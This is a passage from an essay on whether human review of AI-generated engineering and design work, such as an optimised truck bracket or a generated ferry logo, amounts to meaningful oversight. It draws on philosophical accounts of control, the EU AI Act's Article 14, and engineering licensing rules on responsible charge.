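*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designed the floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine, running its own simulations and revising the design when one failed. An automated reviewer then scored each candidate on capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. To pass, a design needed at least 85 points overall and 60 in every category. The best scored 91 and used 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave the agent's design approval in principle.

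This is strong evidence that software can check a great deal, but weaker evidence that the automated reviewer can replace the human one. The team submitted only its highest-scoring design, so nobody knows whether the society would have rejected one that scored 70. The society's experts also raised three rounds of questions, starting with the overall design rationale, and the team refined the design before it passed. Approval in principle covers the concept and leaves detailed design and fabrication for later.

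Sceptics answer that someone must still decide what to simulate, or the overnight analysis will miss whatever the set-up left out. That decision is harder than it looks. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes an earlier study in which designers using Fusion's generative design feature for the first time often failed to produce feasible parts, even though they knew the task and ordinary CAD.

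Checking software can also be wrong or model the wrong thing. CROSS, a safety reporting scheme for structural engineers, has published examples that don't involve generative design. *Unconservative design of flat slab due to software modelling issues* (2024) describes a modelling problem that led a builder to construct an under-designed concrete slab. *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes how an engineer found wrong data for a steel section in an analysis program. A second analysis in the same program would have repeated the error.

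Delegating the calculations does help an engineer who has little time for review. The engineer can't study 40 brackets in an hour, but can spend the hour on the list of loads, which applies to all 40, and have the computer test each bracket against it. The review is still a formality if the engineer merely copies the original list.

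## The case that it depends on conditions, and what the conditions are

On the third view, whether oversight is meaningful depends on whether the reviewer and the job meet certain conditions, which someone can write down and check. The presence of a reviewer is weak evidence by itself, because an engineer who works out the loads afresh and one who copies the old list may spend the same amount of time at the screen and sign the same form. People who take this view can agree with the institutes that designers sometimes control what they make, and with Green that many reviewers can't do what a policy expects of them.

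Two groups of academics have worked out detailed conditions for meaningful human oversight. Neither wrote about design tools, so their conditions apply only loosely to designing a bracket or a logo.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start with weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments and scholars wanted "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what that meant. They argue that putting a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person may only press a button whenever a light comes on. Someone can also have real influence over one part of a process but none over a more important part. For example, an engineer may be able to reject any of forty brackets but not see or change the loads used to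 generate them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it is their own and would respond to strong reasons for acting otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to processes that run through machines and several people, and arrive at two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

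Tracking means that the whole system, people and software together, responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is whether the system would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. One example is an image classifier that separated photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

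For the truck bracket, the main moral reason is that a pump mustn't break loose and hurt someone. An engineer who enters the braking load meets the tracking condition, because for a truck that brakes harder, the same engineer would enter a larger force and the optimiser would return a different shape. If nobody enters the braking load, the bracket could still be safe because the foundry needs thick walls to cast the part and those walls happen to be strong enough. Tracking would fail in that case, because the same process would have produced the same bracket for the harder-braking truck.

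The ferry company's reasons for preferring one logo are mostly commercial, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are concerned with activities that put life, physical integrity, freedom or privacy at risk. The test still works if "moral" is dropped. A designer who rejects candidates because they blur at ticket size passes, since the designer would have kept some of them for a company that only painted its logo on hulls. A manager who types "modern logo for a ferry company" and accepts the first wave logo fails. The model probably draws waves because pictures of ferries have water in them, so a company running a cable ferry across a calm river would get waves too.

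Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what its use may lead to. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The condition fails in this case even though nobody intends any misuse.

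A design office can split the two kinds of understanding in the same way. A software specialist sets up the bracket study and knows that it includes no braking load, but assumes that the signing engineer decides what the part must withstand. The signing engineer accepts responsibility for the part, but believes that the program covers normal road use. The bracket therefore fails the tracing condition even though an engineer has signed for it. It would pass if the signing engineer knew that the optimiser uses only the loads someone enters. The logo also fails if its designer knows that an image model can come close to an existing mark but leaves the matter to the client, who thinks that software only makes new things. It would pass if the designer also expected to answer for the resemblance if a rival complained.

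The tracing condition requires the engineer to know what the tool takes into account, what it leaves out and how its results tend to go wrong. It doesn't require knowing the algorithm, so a part from a black box like Fusion's can still pass.

People can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. An engineer who can't study forty brackets in an hour may likewise be responsible for agreeing to that time limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and that its designers must not make this check unduly difficult. They also say that people can gain control by simplifying the surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A design firm could similarly allow its optimiser only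 for parts with steady, well-known loads.

Control of this kind doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of their cases, both conditions hold even though a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. An engineer who deliberately leaves out the braking load to save metal has the same sort of control over the bracket.

### Four conditions on the overseer

That engineer would fail the test in Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which includes the overseer's intentions. The group, drawn from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, takes reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It then asks what a person needs in order to do that, and gives four conditions:

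- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role requires.

The first three together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The bracket and the logo can each meet or fail every condition:

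| Condition | Bracket, met | Bracket, not met | Logo, met | Logo, not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Production waits for the engineer's decision | The workshop has already cut the parts | Nothing goes to print before the manager approves | The painters have finished the hull |
| Epistemic access | The engineer has the truck's requirements and the list of loads | The engineer sees only a safety factor | The manager has a register search and a one-colour print | The manager sees only a large, bright image |
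| Self-control | The engineer studies two finalists in the morning | The engineer reaches the fortieth bracket after a night without sleep | The manager chooses from six candidates after a break | The manager scrolls through 300 and stops taking them in |
| Fitting intentions | The engineer wants a part that lasts | The engineer's bonus depends on releasing it by Friday, and that decides the matter | The manager wants a mark the company can keep | The manager only wants to please a director who likes waves |

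Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An unattractive option is still a real one, so an engineer whose refusal would delay a delivery by three weeks has causal power. The delay is more likely to affect the engineer's intentions. Accountability can also weaken oversight. Someone who has to file a report after overriding a system may let a doubtful output pass because they can't think of a good justification for the override. A firm that requires written reasons for rejecting a bracket should therefore require them for approving one too.

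Self-control includes attention, so an employer can destroy it by designing a job badly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles when so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, discusses the same four conditions. It suggests that satisfying, motivating work could make suitable intentions more likely, although such work can't rule out overseers with conflicting interests.

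Conflicts of interest are common in design because the engineer who generated a part often reviews it too, and every fault they find means redoing their own work. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager must both prevent unfairness and invite only the candidates who look best. They also list time pressure as a threat to causal power and knowledge, and automation bias as a threat to knowledge, self-control and intentions, so a single bad arrangement can make several of these conditions fail.

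Some evidence from outside design suggests that the conditions affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. The result concerns what people felt rather than how well they checked, but an engineer who can never really refuse a bracket may come to feel much the same about it.

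Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call a person effective if they are effective enough for the context. The account's main weakness is that it does not say how much of each condition is enough. A defender of current practice and a sceptic could accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether an engineer with one hour to review a design meets them. For a load-bearing part, a reasonable minimum is enough time and information to make at least one check that could contradict the tool's figures.

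### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written some of these conditions into its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that it adopted in 2024. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems. Their providers, meaning roughly the companies that develop them or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

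- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Sterz and colleagues link the last two abilities to causal power and self-control, and link understanding the system and interpreting its output to epistemic access. They find little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also note that the list omits the system's input, which would be a serious gap for an optimiser. An engineer could interpret a stress plot perfectly, have full power to override the result, and never learn that the set-up lacked a braking load. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since an engineer can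 know about the bias and still trust the number on the screen. Article 14 goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Ordinary design tools almost certainly fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is by having a use listed in Annex III of the Act. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* summarises these uses as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Design work is not on the list. The second is under product safety law, if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment.

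The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the regulated product. One example is AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is efficiency, but it can still count as a safety component if a malfunction could cause carbon monoxide to form. That software runs inside the appliance, whereas the optimiser that shaped the pump bracket stays in the design office and only the bracket goes on the truck. The definition therefore appears to exclude the optimiser, though this is an inference. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

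The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, supports the same conclusion. AI used solely for aspects of performance optimisation or user assistance that don't concern safety no longer qualifies as a safety component. There is an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a badly designed bracket could do that. But the amended definition still begins with "a component of a product or of an AI system", and a program that only helps design the truck isn't a component of it.

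Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the general start date of 2 August 2026. They left the wording of Article 14 alone but postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. AI in machinery will come mainly under the EU's separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add corresponding requirements by 2 August 2028.

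Image models do have duties under another part of the Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows transparency rules, including the marking of synthetic content, applying from 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for some systems already on the market. These rules could help someone find out that software generated the ferry logo, but they don't require anyone to check the logo.

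### Three questions to ask about a design

A design firm can apply the philosophers' conditions in practice by asking three questions about the person who oversees a design: whether the result would have differed without them, whether they could have refused it, and whether they can explain its main features. The first question draws on tracking and causal power, the second on causal power and self-control, and the third on tracing and epistemic access. If all three answers are yes, the person has probably exercised substantive judgement. The licensing rules on responsible charge are a legal version of such conditions.

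The first question should be asked separately about the design's features and its faults. The engineer who spent twenty rounds shaping the bracket never entered the braking load. Without this engineer, the bracket would have looked quite different, but the missing load would still have gone unnoticed. The engineer's oversight meaningfully shaped the design, but it was only nominal as a safeguard against that fault.

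Refusal has to be possible in practice, which depends on what would have happened afterward. The engineer could have refused if the workshop would have waited for another design, but had almost no real power to refuse if the manager would simply have found someone else to sign. Even then, a refusal might at least have put the problem on record.

The person overseeing the design should be able to explain its main features, though not every curve. For the bracket, the engineer should be able to say roughly what each arm carries, why the part is aluminium and which load governs its thickness. "The software put it there" doesn't count as an explanation. For the logo, the designer should be able to say why it has a wave and why the lettering is heavy. People can invent good reasons afterwards, so it helps to ask what would have changed their mind. An engineer who understands the bracket's third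 arm can say which load would have to be removed to make that arm unnecessary.

Intentions have no separate question because a firm can't observe them directly, but they affect the answers to the other questions. For example, an engineer who has the power to stop a faulty bracket but wouldn't use it, for fear of losing a bonus, fails the first question when it is asked about faults.

### The reviewer who rightly approves everything

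Suppose an excellent engineer checks each of forty brackets against a fresh list of loads, finds nothing wrong and approves them all. The same forty brackets would have gone into production without the review, so the engineer seems to fail the first question, as does a colleague who approved another forty without opening the files. A test that gives both of them the same result looks useless, and it even seems to reward reviewers for making pointless changes to prove they were there.

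This is the strongest objection to the test, and it can be answered by asking what each reviewer would have done with a faulty design. The excellent engineer would have stopped a bracket with no allowance for braking, and the colleague would have approved it. That difference exists even on a day when every bracket is sound. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that Fischer and Ravizza use imagined alternatives in the same way, to show how the actual process is disposed to respond. On their account, the person doesn't need to be able to bring those alternatives about.

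Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they illustrate with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. Federer did win, but the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final because rain had interrupted play. The viewer is right, and with good reason, but doesn't know who won, because the broadcast would have looked the same if Federer had gone on to lose. The colleague's forty approvals are correct but show even less knowledge, because nothing about the brackets affected them.

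The second half of Nozick's theory is that someone who knows a thing would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different and it remained true. Similarly, a good reviewer lets sound designs through as well as stopping faulty ones. A reviewer who rejected every bracket would stop all the faulty ones, but would respond to differences between the brackets no better than the colleague who approves them all.

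The first question should therefore cover a reviewer's work over time as well as the single result. Removing the excellent engineer would change nothing about these forty brackets, but over several years it would let some faulty parts onto the road. This defends the engineer only as a safeguard, because someone who would catch any fault but has changed nothing still hasn't shaped the brackets.

It is hard to observe what a reviewer would have done had a design been faulty, and a short record of approvals reveals little. At the earlier fault rate of 2%, a batch of 40 independent designs has about a 45% chance of being entirely sound, in which case a careful reviewer and a careless one would leave identical records. Over 200 designs the chance falls to about 2%, so 200 approvals without a refusal would look suspicious. But if only one design in a thousand is faulty, there is an 82% chance that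 all 200 are sound. As the tool improves, it therefore takes longer to tell the two reviewers apart by their records, and a firm that can't wait has to plant faults and check whether its reviewers find them.

Whether oversight is meaningful also depends on the kind of fault. Many engineers would spot a thin neck in the metal, fewer would notice that a spanner has no room to turn, and fewer still would notice that a load is missing from the screen. Fischer and Ravizza require a response to strong reasons in "a sufficiently broad range of circumstances", and for a bracket that range should at least include the faults that could injure someone. An engineer may meet that standard for thin necks but not for missing loads, so a firm that relies on the review should say which faults it expects the engineer to catch.

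## What licensing bodies require of engineers and architects

Engineers and architects already work under such conditions, and a licensing board can fine those who ignore them or take away their licences. In the United States, each state has its own boards, and building departments generally won't accept plans for a large building without a licensed engineer's or architect's seal. A truck bracket might never need a seal, since many states exempt manufacturers' own engineers from licensing, but this example assumes that it does.

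### Four tests for a seal

Under the North Carolina Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct*, engineers may seal a document only if they had responsible charge of the work "through direct control and personal supervision". The state last amended this rule in 2011, well before today's image and language models. For work that an engineer delegates, it sets four tests. The engineer must:

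- have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and at the end;
- be personally aware of the scope of the work, its limitations and any special requirements;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show knowledge of the work;
- accept full responsibility for it.

An engineer who first looks at the forty brackets after the last run has not reviewed work in progress, and so fails the first test however carefully they choose among them. An engineer who paused after the first run, saw a narrow neck and set a minimum thickness has a much better case. Omitting the braking load fails the second test, because trucks brake whether or not that load was entered in the program. To pass the third, the engineer should be able to say what load each arm carries. Anyone can pass the fourth by signing, so a rule with only that test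 would allow nominal oversight.

The burden of proof is on the engineer, who must keep the calculations, drawings and other records that demonstrate responsible charge. These records help distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one even when every design is sound, because only the careful one has a fresh list of loads and a page of hand calculations. An engineer who did all the work but kept no record could still lose a case.

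The rule also helps an engineer who refuses to sign but whose manager would just find someone else to do it. If someone overrules a licensee's judgement and this endangers the public, the licensee must warn the employer, the client and any appropriate regulator of the possible consequences. A manager who knows this has a reason to take the refusal seriously.

### One engineer, two reviews

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the idea of responsible charge to generated work. It is case 24-2 of the Board of Ethical Review at the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American membership body. NSPE doesn't license anyone, but the board publishes opinions on how engineers should behave.

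Engineer A, an experienced, licensed environmental engineer, had been observing a groundwater site for more than a year. Client W asked for a report on a newly recognised contaminant, with an analysis of the site's monitoring data, and for plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had retired. Engineer A therefore used open-source AI software to draft the report and an AI-assisted drafting tool to produce preliminary plans. The drafting tool was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it.

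Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied wording, then made small changes to the language, sealed the report and sent it to the client as a draft. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. Engineer A didn't mention AI in connection with the report or the plans.

The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The introduction was unusually polished, while the section on the monitoring data needed small edits for grammar and clarity. The plans were much worse, because some dimensions didn't line up and safety features that local regulations required were missing. The client told Engineer A to revise them.

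The ethics board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, but had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out necessary technical citations.
2. Using AI for the plans wasn't unethical in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans and giving them to the client.
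3. Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

Engineer A checked one document well and the other badly, though the same licence was at stake both times. The board didn't consider Engineer A incompetent, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the difference. The difference suggests that the loss of the mentor mattered, because Engineer A was then relying on generated plans without proper oversight. The client found the faults, which a project can't count on when the client isn't an expert.

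### When review comes too late

NSPE defines responsible charge as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Engineers must make the engineering decisions themselves or supervise and control those who do. Someone who reviews a document after it is prepared, without having helped develop it, doesn't have responsible charge.

A strict reading of this requirement could prevent an engineer from sealing anything that a generator produced. The optimiser determined how many arms the bracket has, and the engineer first saw them in a finished shape. Whether the engineer can seal the design depends partly on whether software counts as one of the "others" whom an engineer supervises. The ethics board seems to accept that it does, since it compares using AI to directing an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, question the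 results, and understand them before accepting them. An engineer who chooses the loads, corrects the set-up between runs and works out why each arm is there can plausibly claim involvement from start to finish, even though the software determined where the metal went.

Case 24-2 is harder to reconcile with the definition. Engineer A wasn't obviously more involved in generating the report than in generating the plans. For both, Engineer A supplied the client's information and let the software produce a first version, with a few extra prompts for the report. Yet the board found that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control, and its reasons mostly concerned the later checking. Engineer A's knowledge of the site can't explain the different verdicts, because Engineer A could have applied it equally to the plans. In practice, the board let a thorough review make up for slight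 involvement, which the definition doesn't allow.

The board had considered a simpler kind of software in 1990, when it decided in case 90-6 that engineers could ethically seal documents made with a computer-assisted drafting and design system, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or directed and controlled the people who did. The board regarded ordinary computer-aided drafting as an improvement in drawing. It was more worried about systems that also helped with design, which engineers might use as a "crutch or substitute for judgement", and it expected artificial intelligence to come next.

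If a drafter draws a plate 12 mm thick, somebody has normally already decided on that thickness, and the engineer's review confirms that the drawing matches the decision. When an optimiser returns an arm 12 mm wide, no person has yet decided on the width. The engineer has to make that decision during the review, and a cursory review may mean that nobody makes it.

Agents leave engineers even less room for involvement. In the stent experiment by Starostina and colleagues, the agent ran up to 15 simulations without human intervention, so a licensed engineer who arrived at the end would struggle to meet North Carolina's test about work in progress. MechFoundry's six approval gates could provide that involvement, but only if the engineer answers them rather than leaving them to another agent.

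### Reproducing the output without AI

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) has added a more demanding condition. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved in July 2025, tell licensees to oversee everything they enter into the software and to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Evans (2026), the board's assistant executive director, shortens this to "Work must be reproducible without AI" in the training slides *Rules of Professional Conduct*.

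The condition makes sense for Engineer A's report, which an environmental engineer could have written more slowly without the software. It also excludes people who use a generator to take on work they don't understand. In an early example, case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as making the design of any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse. The engineer then offered to design and build facilities despite having no experience of such work, which NSPE's board found unethical.

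An optimised bracket is more difficult. The engineer can check the finished part by repeating the finite element analysis with independent loads, which takes an hour or more, but finding the same shape without the optimiser is much harder. Even a very crude bracket, with only 20 places where the metal can either stay or go, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible designs, and analysing them all at one an hour would take about 120 years. Neither an engineer nor an optimiser would try every design, but an engineer working from experience would probably end up with a different bracket, perhaps a heavier one that was just as safe.

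"Reproducing the output" could mean at least three things here:

| What the engineer must reproduce | Can an engineer do it for the bracket? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The same shape | Hardly ever | That the optimiser wasn't needed |
| The weight, stresses and deflections of that shape | Yes, with ordinary analysis software | That the reported performance is right for the loads entered |
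| Some bracket that does the same job | Yes, if the engineer is competent | That the engineer understands the problem |

Requiring the same shape would exclude the designs for which an optimiser is most useful, those that McClelland says an engineer would never have come up with. Reproducing the figures and being able to design a workable alternative seems a better standard, and it fits the guideline's stated aim of preserving responsible charge. But the wording doesn't settle which standard applies. Another passage says that a licensee should be able to understand and replicate results "and, if necessary," reproduce them, without explaining how replicating differs from reproducing. Engineers must prove that they had responsible charge, and they can't be sure that the board will apply the easier standard.

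The guideline doesn't define AI either, so the condition may not apply to an optimiser that only computes stresses and moves material. The engineer could use such an optimiser to reproduce a shape that came from a trained model. Different requirements might then apply to two identical brackets because different kinds of program produced them, although a missing braking load would be equally dangerous in both.

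### Regulators that ask for checks

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors took a lighter approach in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), which treats AI as a tool like other software. The board advises licensees to check that outputs are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, and not to use AI on projects outside their competence. It concluded that its existing rules were adequate. An engineer who tested the finished bracket thoroughly would probably satisfy this advice, but NSPE's definition would also require the engineer to have been involved in developing it.

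In 2025 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, adopted a statement that engineers should independently check AI results before using them and document the methods, data sources and assumptions. NCEES also urged boards to write specific guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), in which it explained that the state had not adopted the statement into law or rule. The independent check is therefore advice in Idaho, though skipping it could still reflect badly on an engineer who faces a complaint.

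Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board who is not a licensed engineer, offers a personal framework in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). The newsletter carries a notice that its articles don't necessarily reflect NCEES policy. Cornett compares AI to a chainsaw, a useful tool that is hazardous without a guard. She thinks it is safest to start with administrative work such as scheduling, before using AI on anything an engineer will seal. She also argues that investigators should ask not only whether a licensee used AI, but whether it was the right tool, whether the licensee used it properly and under appropriate oversight, and whether the licensee accepts full responsibility. These questions are sensible, but an investigator would still need something like North Carolina's four tests to decide what "appropriate" means.

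PEGNL, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, gives more detailed instructions. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires members to verify AI-generated designs and calculations independently, though they need not reproduce the work. In one of its examples of appropriate use, which is similar to the bracket example, an engineer uses AI to optimise a structural design, then manually verifies the result against codes and practice standards. One of its examples of inappropriate use is submitting unverified AI drawings as final work.

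PEGNL also wants members to test the tool itself on problems with known answers. For the bracket, the engineer could give the program one straight aluminium arm, 150 mm long, 12 mm wide and 6 mm thick, with the 94-newton braking force at its end. Beam theory predicts how far the end will move:

δ = 4FL³ / (Ebt³)

E is the stiffness of the metal, about 69,000 megapascals for aluminium, and the other symbols are the same as in the stress formula. The answer is about 7.1 mm. If the program gives 3 mm, the engineer should find out why before trusting it with a more complicated shape. A result of 7 mm means the program's mechanics are probably sound, but it doesn't show whether the real set-up includes every load. PEGNL partly addresses this by applying its expectations about data to how a member defines the problem.

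PEGNL's verification rule lets members use "traditional methods or professional judgment", and the second option is a weak point. Traditional methods produce a calculation that someone else can inspect, whereas professional judgment might mean only that an experienced engineer looked at a bracket and thought it seemed strong enough. The guideline does require auditable records of the steps a member took to validate the work, so a member who relied on judgment alone would at least have to record that.

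### Responsible control in architecture

For architects, the equivalent of responsible charge is responsible control. The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), to which the state boards belong, published its position on AI in 2024. Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reports that NCARB said architects must remain in responsible control and accountable for every technical submission under their seal. NCARB also planned to reassess with the boards whether the terms of responsible control deal properly with AI tools.

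In a survey of architects, NCARB defines responsible control as responsibility for exercising "ultimate authority" over a project's design and technical decisions, together with the knowledge and ability to "oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. Unlike NSPE, NCARB doesn't say that reviewing work after it has been prepared is not enough. An architect who gave an image model a short prompt and later checked the resulting floor plan would have a better chance of meeting this definition than NSPE's. NCARB also asks the architects whether the definition adequately allows them to use AI, and whether AI will change the accountability that comes with responsible control.

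The reassessment had not led to a proposed change by the middle of 2026. The California Architects Board's *Board Meeting* (2026) papers for February contain the three draft resolutions that NCARB's directors sent to the state boards in January, on recognising British architects, tidying up old policies, and certifying architects who passed earlier versions of the licensing exam. The California Architects Board's (2026) May agenda lists the same three, a month before NCARB's members were due to vote. NCARB's (2026) March newsletter describes work on new routes to a licence and on where the design professions overlap, but doesn't mention the reassessment. A committee may still be working on it. California's board has discussed AI with a former state vehicle regulator and plans to update its own regulations to reflect current technology.

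### Telling the client

NSPE's opinion is inconsistent about disclosure. In the discussion, the board says that AI had "fundamentally shaped" Engineer A's report and plans, and that this warranted disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work. In the conclusion, it says Engineer A had no obligation to disclose. An engineer looking for a rule would probably follow the conclusion, though telling the client would be good practice.

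PEGNL has firmer rules, under which members must disclose AI use when it materially influences what they deliver and tell clients when it affects a project's outcome, timing or cost. Their documents should also identify the tools and data they used and how they verified the results. This last requirement helps oversight most, because a client told only that "AI assisted with the design" can't tell whether anyone checked the bracket. If the documents list the loads, the client may notice that braking is missing.

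Many clients may not ask whether engineers used AI. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study for American engineering firms, drew on 21 interviews with people from engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, AI consultancies, licensing authorities, and the legal and insurance professions. Most of the public clients had little interest in whether firms used AI. One said, "I care whether the answer is right." But a couple of participants reported that some infrastructure owners are adding contract terms about AI, on matters such as disclosure, approval and confidentiality. Under NSPE's third conclusion, a contract term requiring disclosure would make it a duty rather than a recommendation.

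### Whether liability leads to scrutiny

Participants in the ACEC study agreed that the licensed engineer remains responsible when AI has done part of the work. Legal and insurance specialists told the researchers that liability comes from failing to take reasonable care, and that an AI error becomes a legal problem when an engineer relies on it without proper review. On this view, liability gives engineers a reason to scrutinize AI output, because doing so is their best defence. PEGNL also states that members can't blame software for their results in disciplinary proceedings.

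The study reports informed opinions about how engineers ought to respond. It didn't measure how long reviews take or how many faults reviewers find, and its participants weren't a representative sample. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the opposing possibility, that the signature mainly determines who takes the blame.

A rough calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose an independent check of the bracket takes three hours and costs $450. There is a 2% chance that it would find a serious fault, and a one in ten chance that such a fault, if missed, would lead to a case against the engineer. Skipping the check then carries a 0.2% chance of a case:

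0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

The New York State Board for Architecture's *Board Meeting* (2026) papers mention a recent $30,000 fine for unauthorised use of a seal. With a fine of that size, the expected penalty for skipping the check is $60, far less than the check costs. Fear of a case would justify the three hours on its own only if a case cost the engineer more than $225,000. A lawsuit or a lost licence could cost that much, but insurance may cover part of a lawsuit. Many engineers would do the check anyway because they don't want the bracket to hurt anyone.

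This calculation depends heavily on the chance of a case, which seems to be low. Evans reports that North Carolina's board had 164 cases in the 2025 financial year, of which 29% concerned professional engineers. That is about 48 cases among roughly 34,000 licensed engineers, or about one for every 700. Members of the public brought 47% of the engineering cases and other engineers brought 21%. People usually complain when they can see that something is wrong, so an engineer who seals forty generated brackets without looking at them is unlikely to attract a complaint if all forty hold.

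Disciplinary cases over poorly supervised AI design work are hard to find, but boards do pursue people who falsely claim responsible charge. In January 2026, Oklahoma heard a case in which a firm had presented engineering plans as properly prepared and reviewed under responsible charge. An engineer who had left the firm in 2023 told the board that the plans weren't his work and he hadn't authorised them. The published account of the case doesn't mention AI. Evans describes a national rise in fraudulent seals, often from freelancers who find customers online and use real licence numbers. Evans adds that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents.

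Forgery is easier to prove than a cursory review because an engineer can testify that a seal isn't theirs. To punish a cursory review, a board must establish what the engineer did before sealing. Putting the burden of proof on the licensee makes this easier, provided someone asks for the records.

Courts may examine how engineers oversee AI tools before licensing boards do. A couple of participants in the ACEC study said that litigation over AI-assisted engineering is beginning to develop, and that its focus may shift from whether a firm used AI to how its engineers reviewed and documented their decisions. According to the study, firms may also one day have to explain why they didn't use AI to help with a review. An engineer could then be criticised both for trusting the optimiser and for not running an automated check on it.

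Responsibility could also extend beyond the person who signs. NSPE holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If a state adopted that as law, the developers of an optimiser might have to answer for a dangerous default setting, though the bracket's engineer would still have to answer for the missing braking load. A board could find such omissions before a part fails by auditing the records behind a random sample of sealed designs. The chance of being caught would then depend on how well the engineer reviewed the design rather than on whether the part failed.

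## Whether choosing an output makes someone its author

An engineer who puts their seal on a bracket's design takes responsibility for it, whoever or whatever determined its shape. But taking responsibility for a logo doesn't make someone its author, because authorship in copyright depends on being the source of the work. Many people who use image models do little to a picture except choose it, so their claim to authorship depends on whether choosing can count as making.

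### Choosing a finished thing and making one

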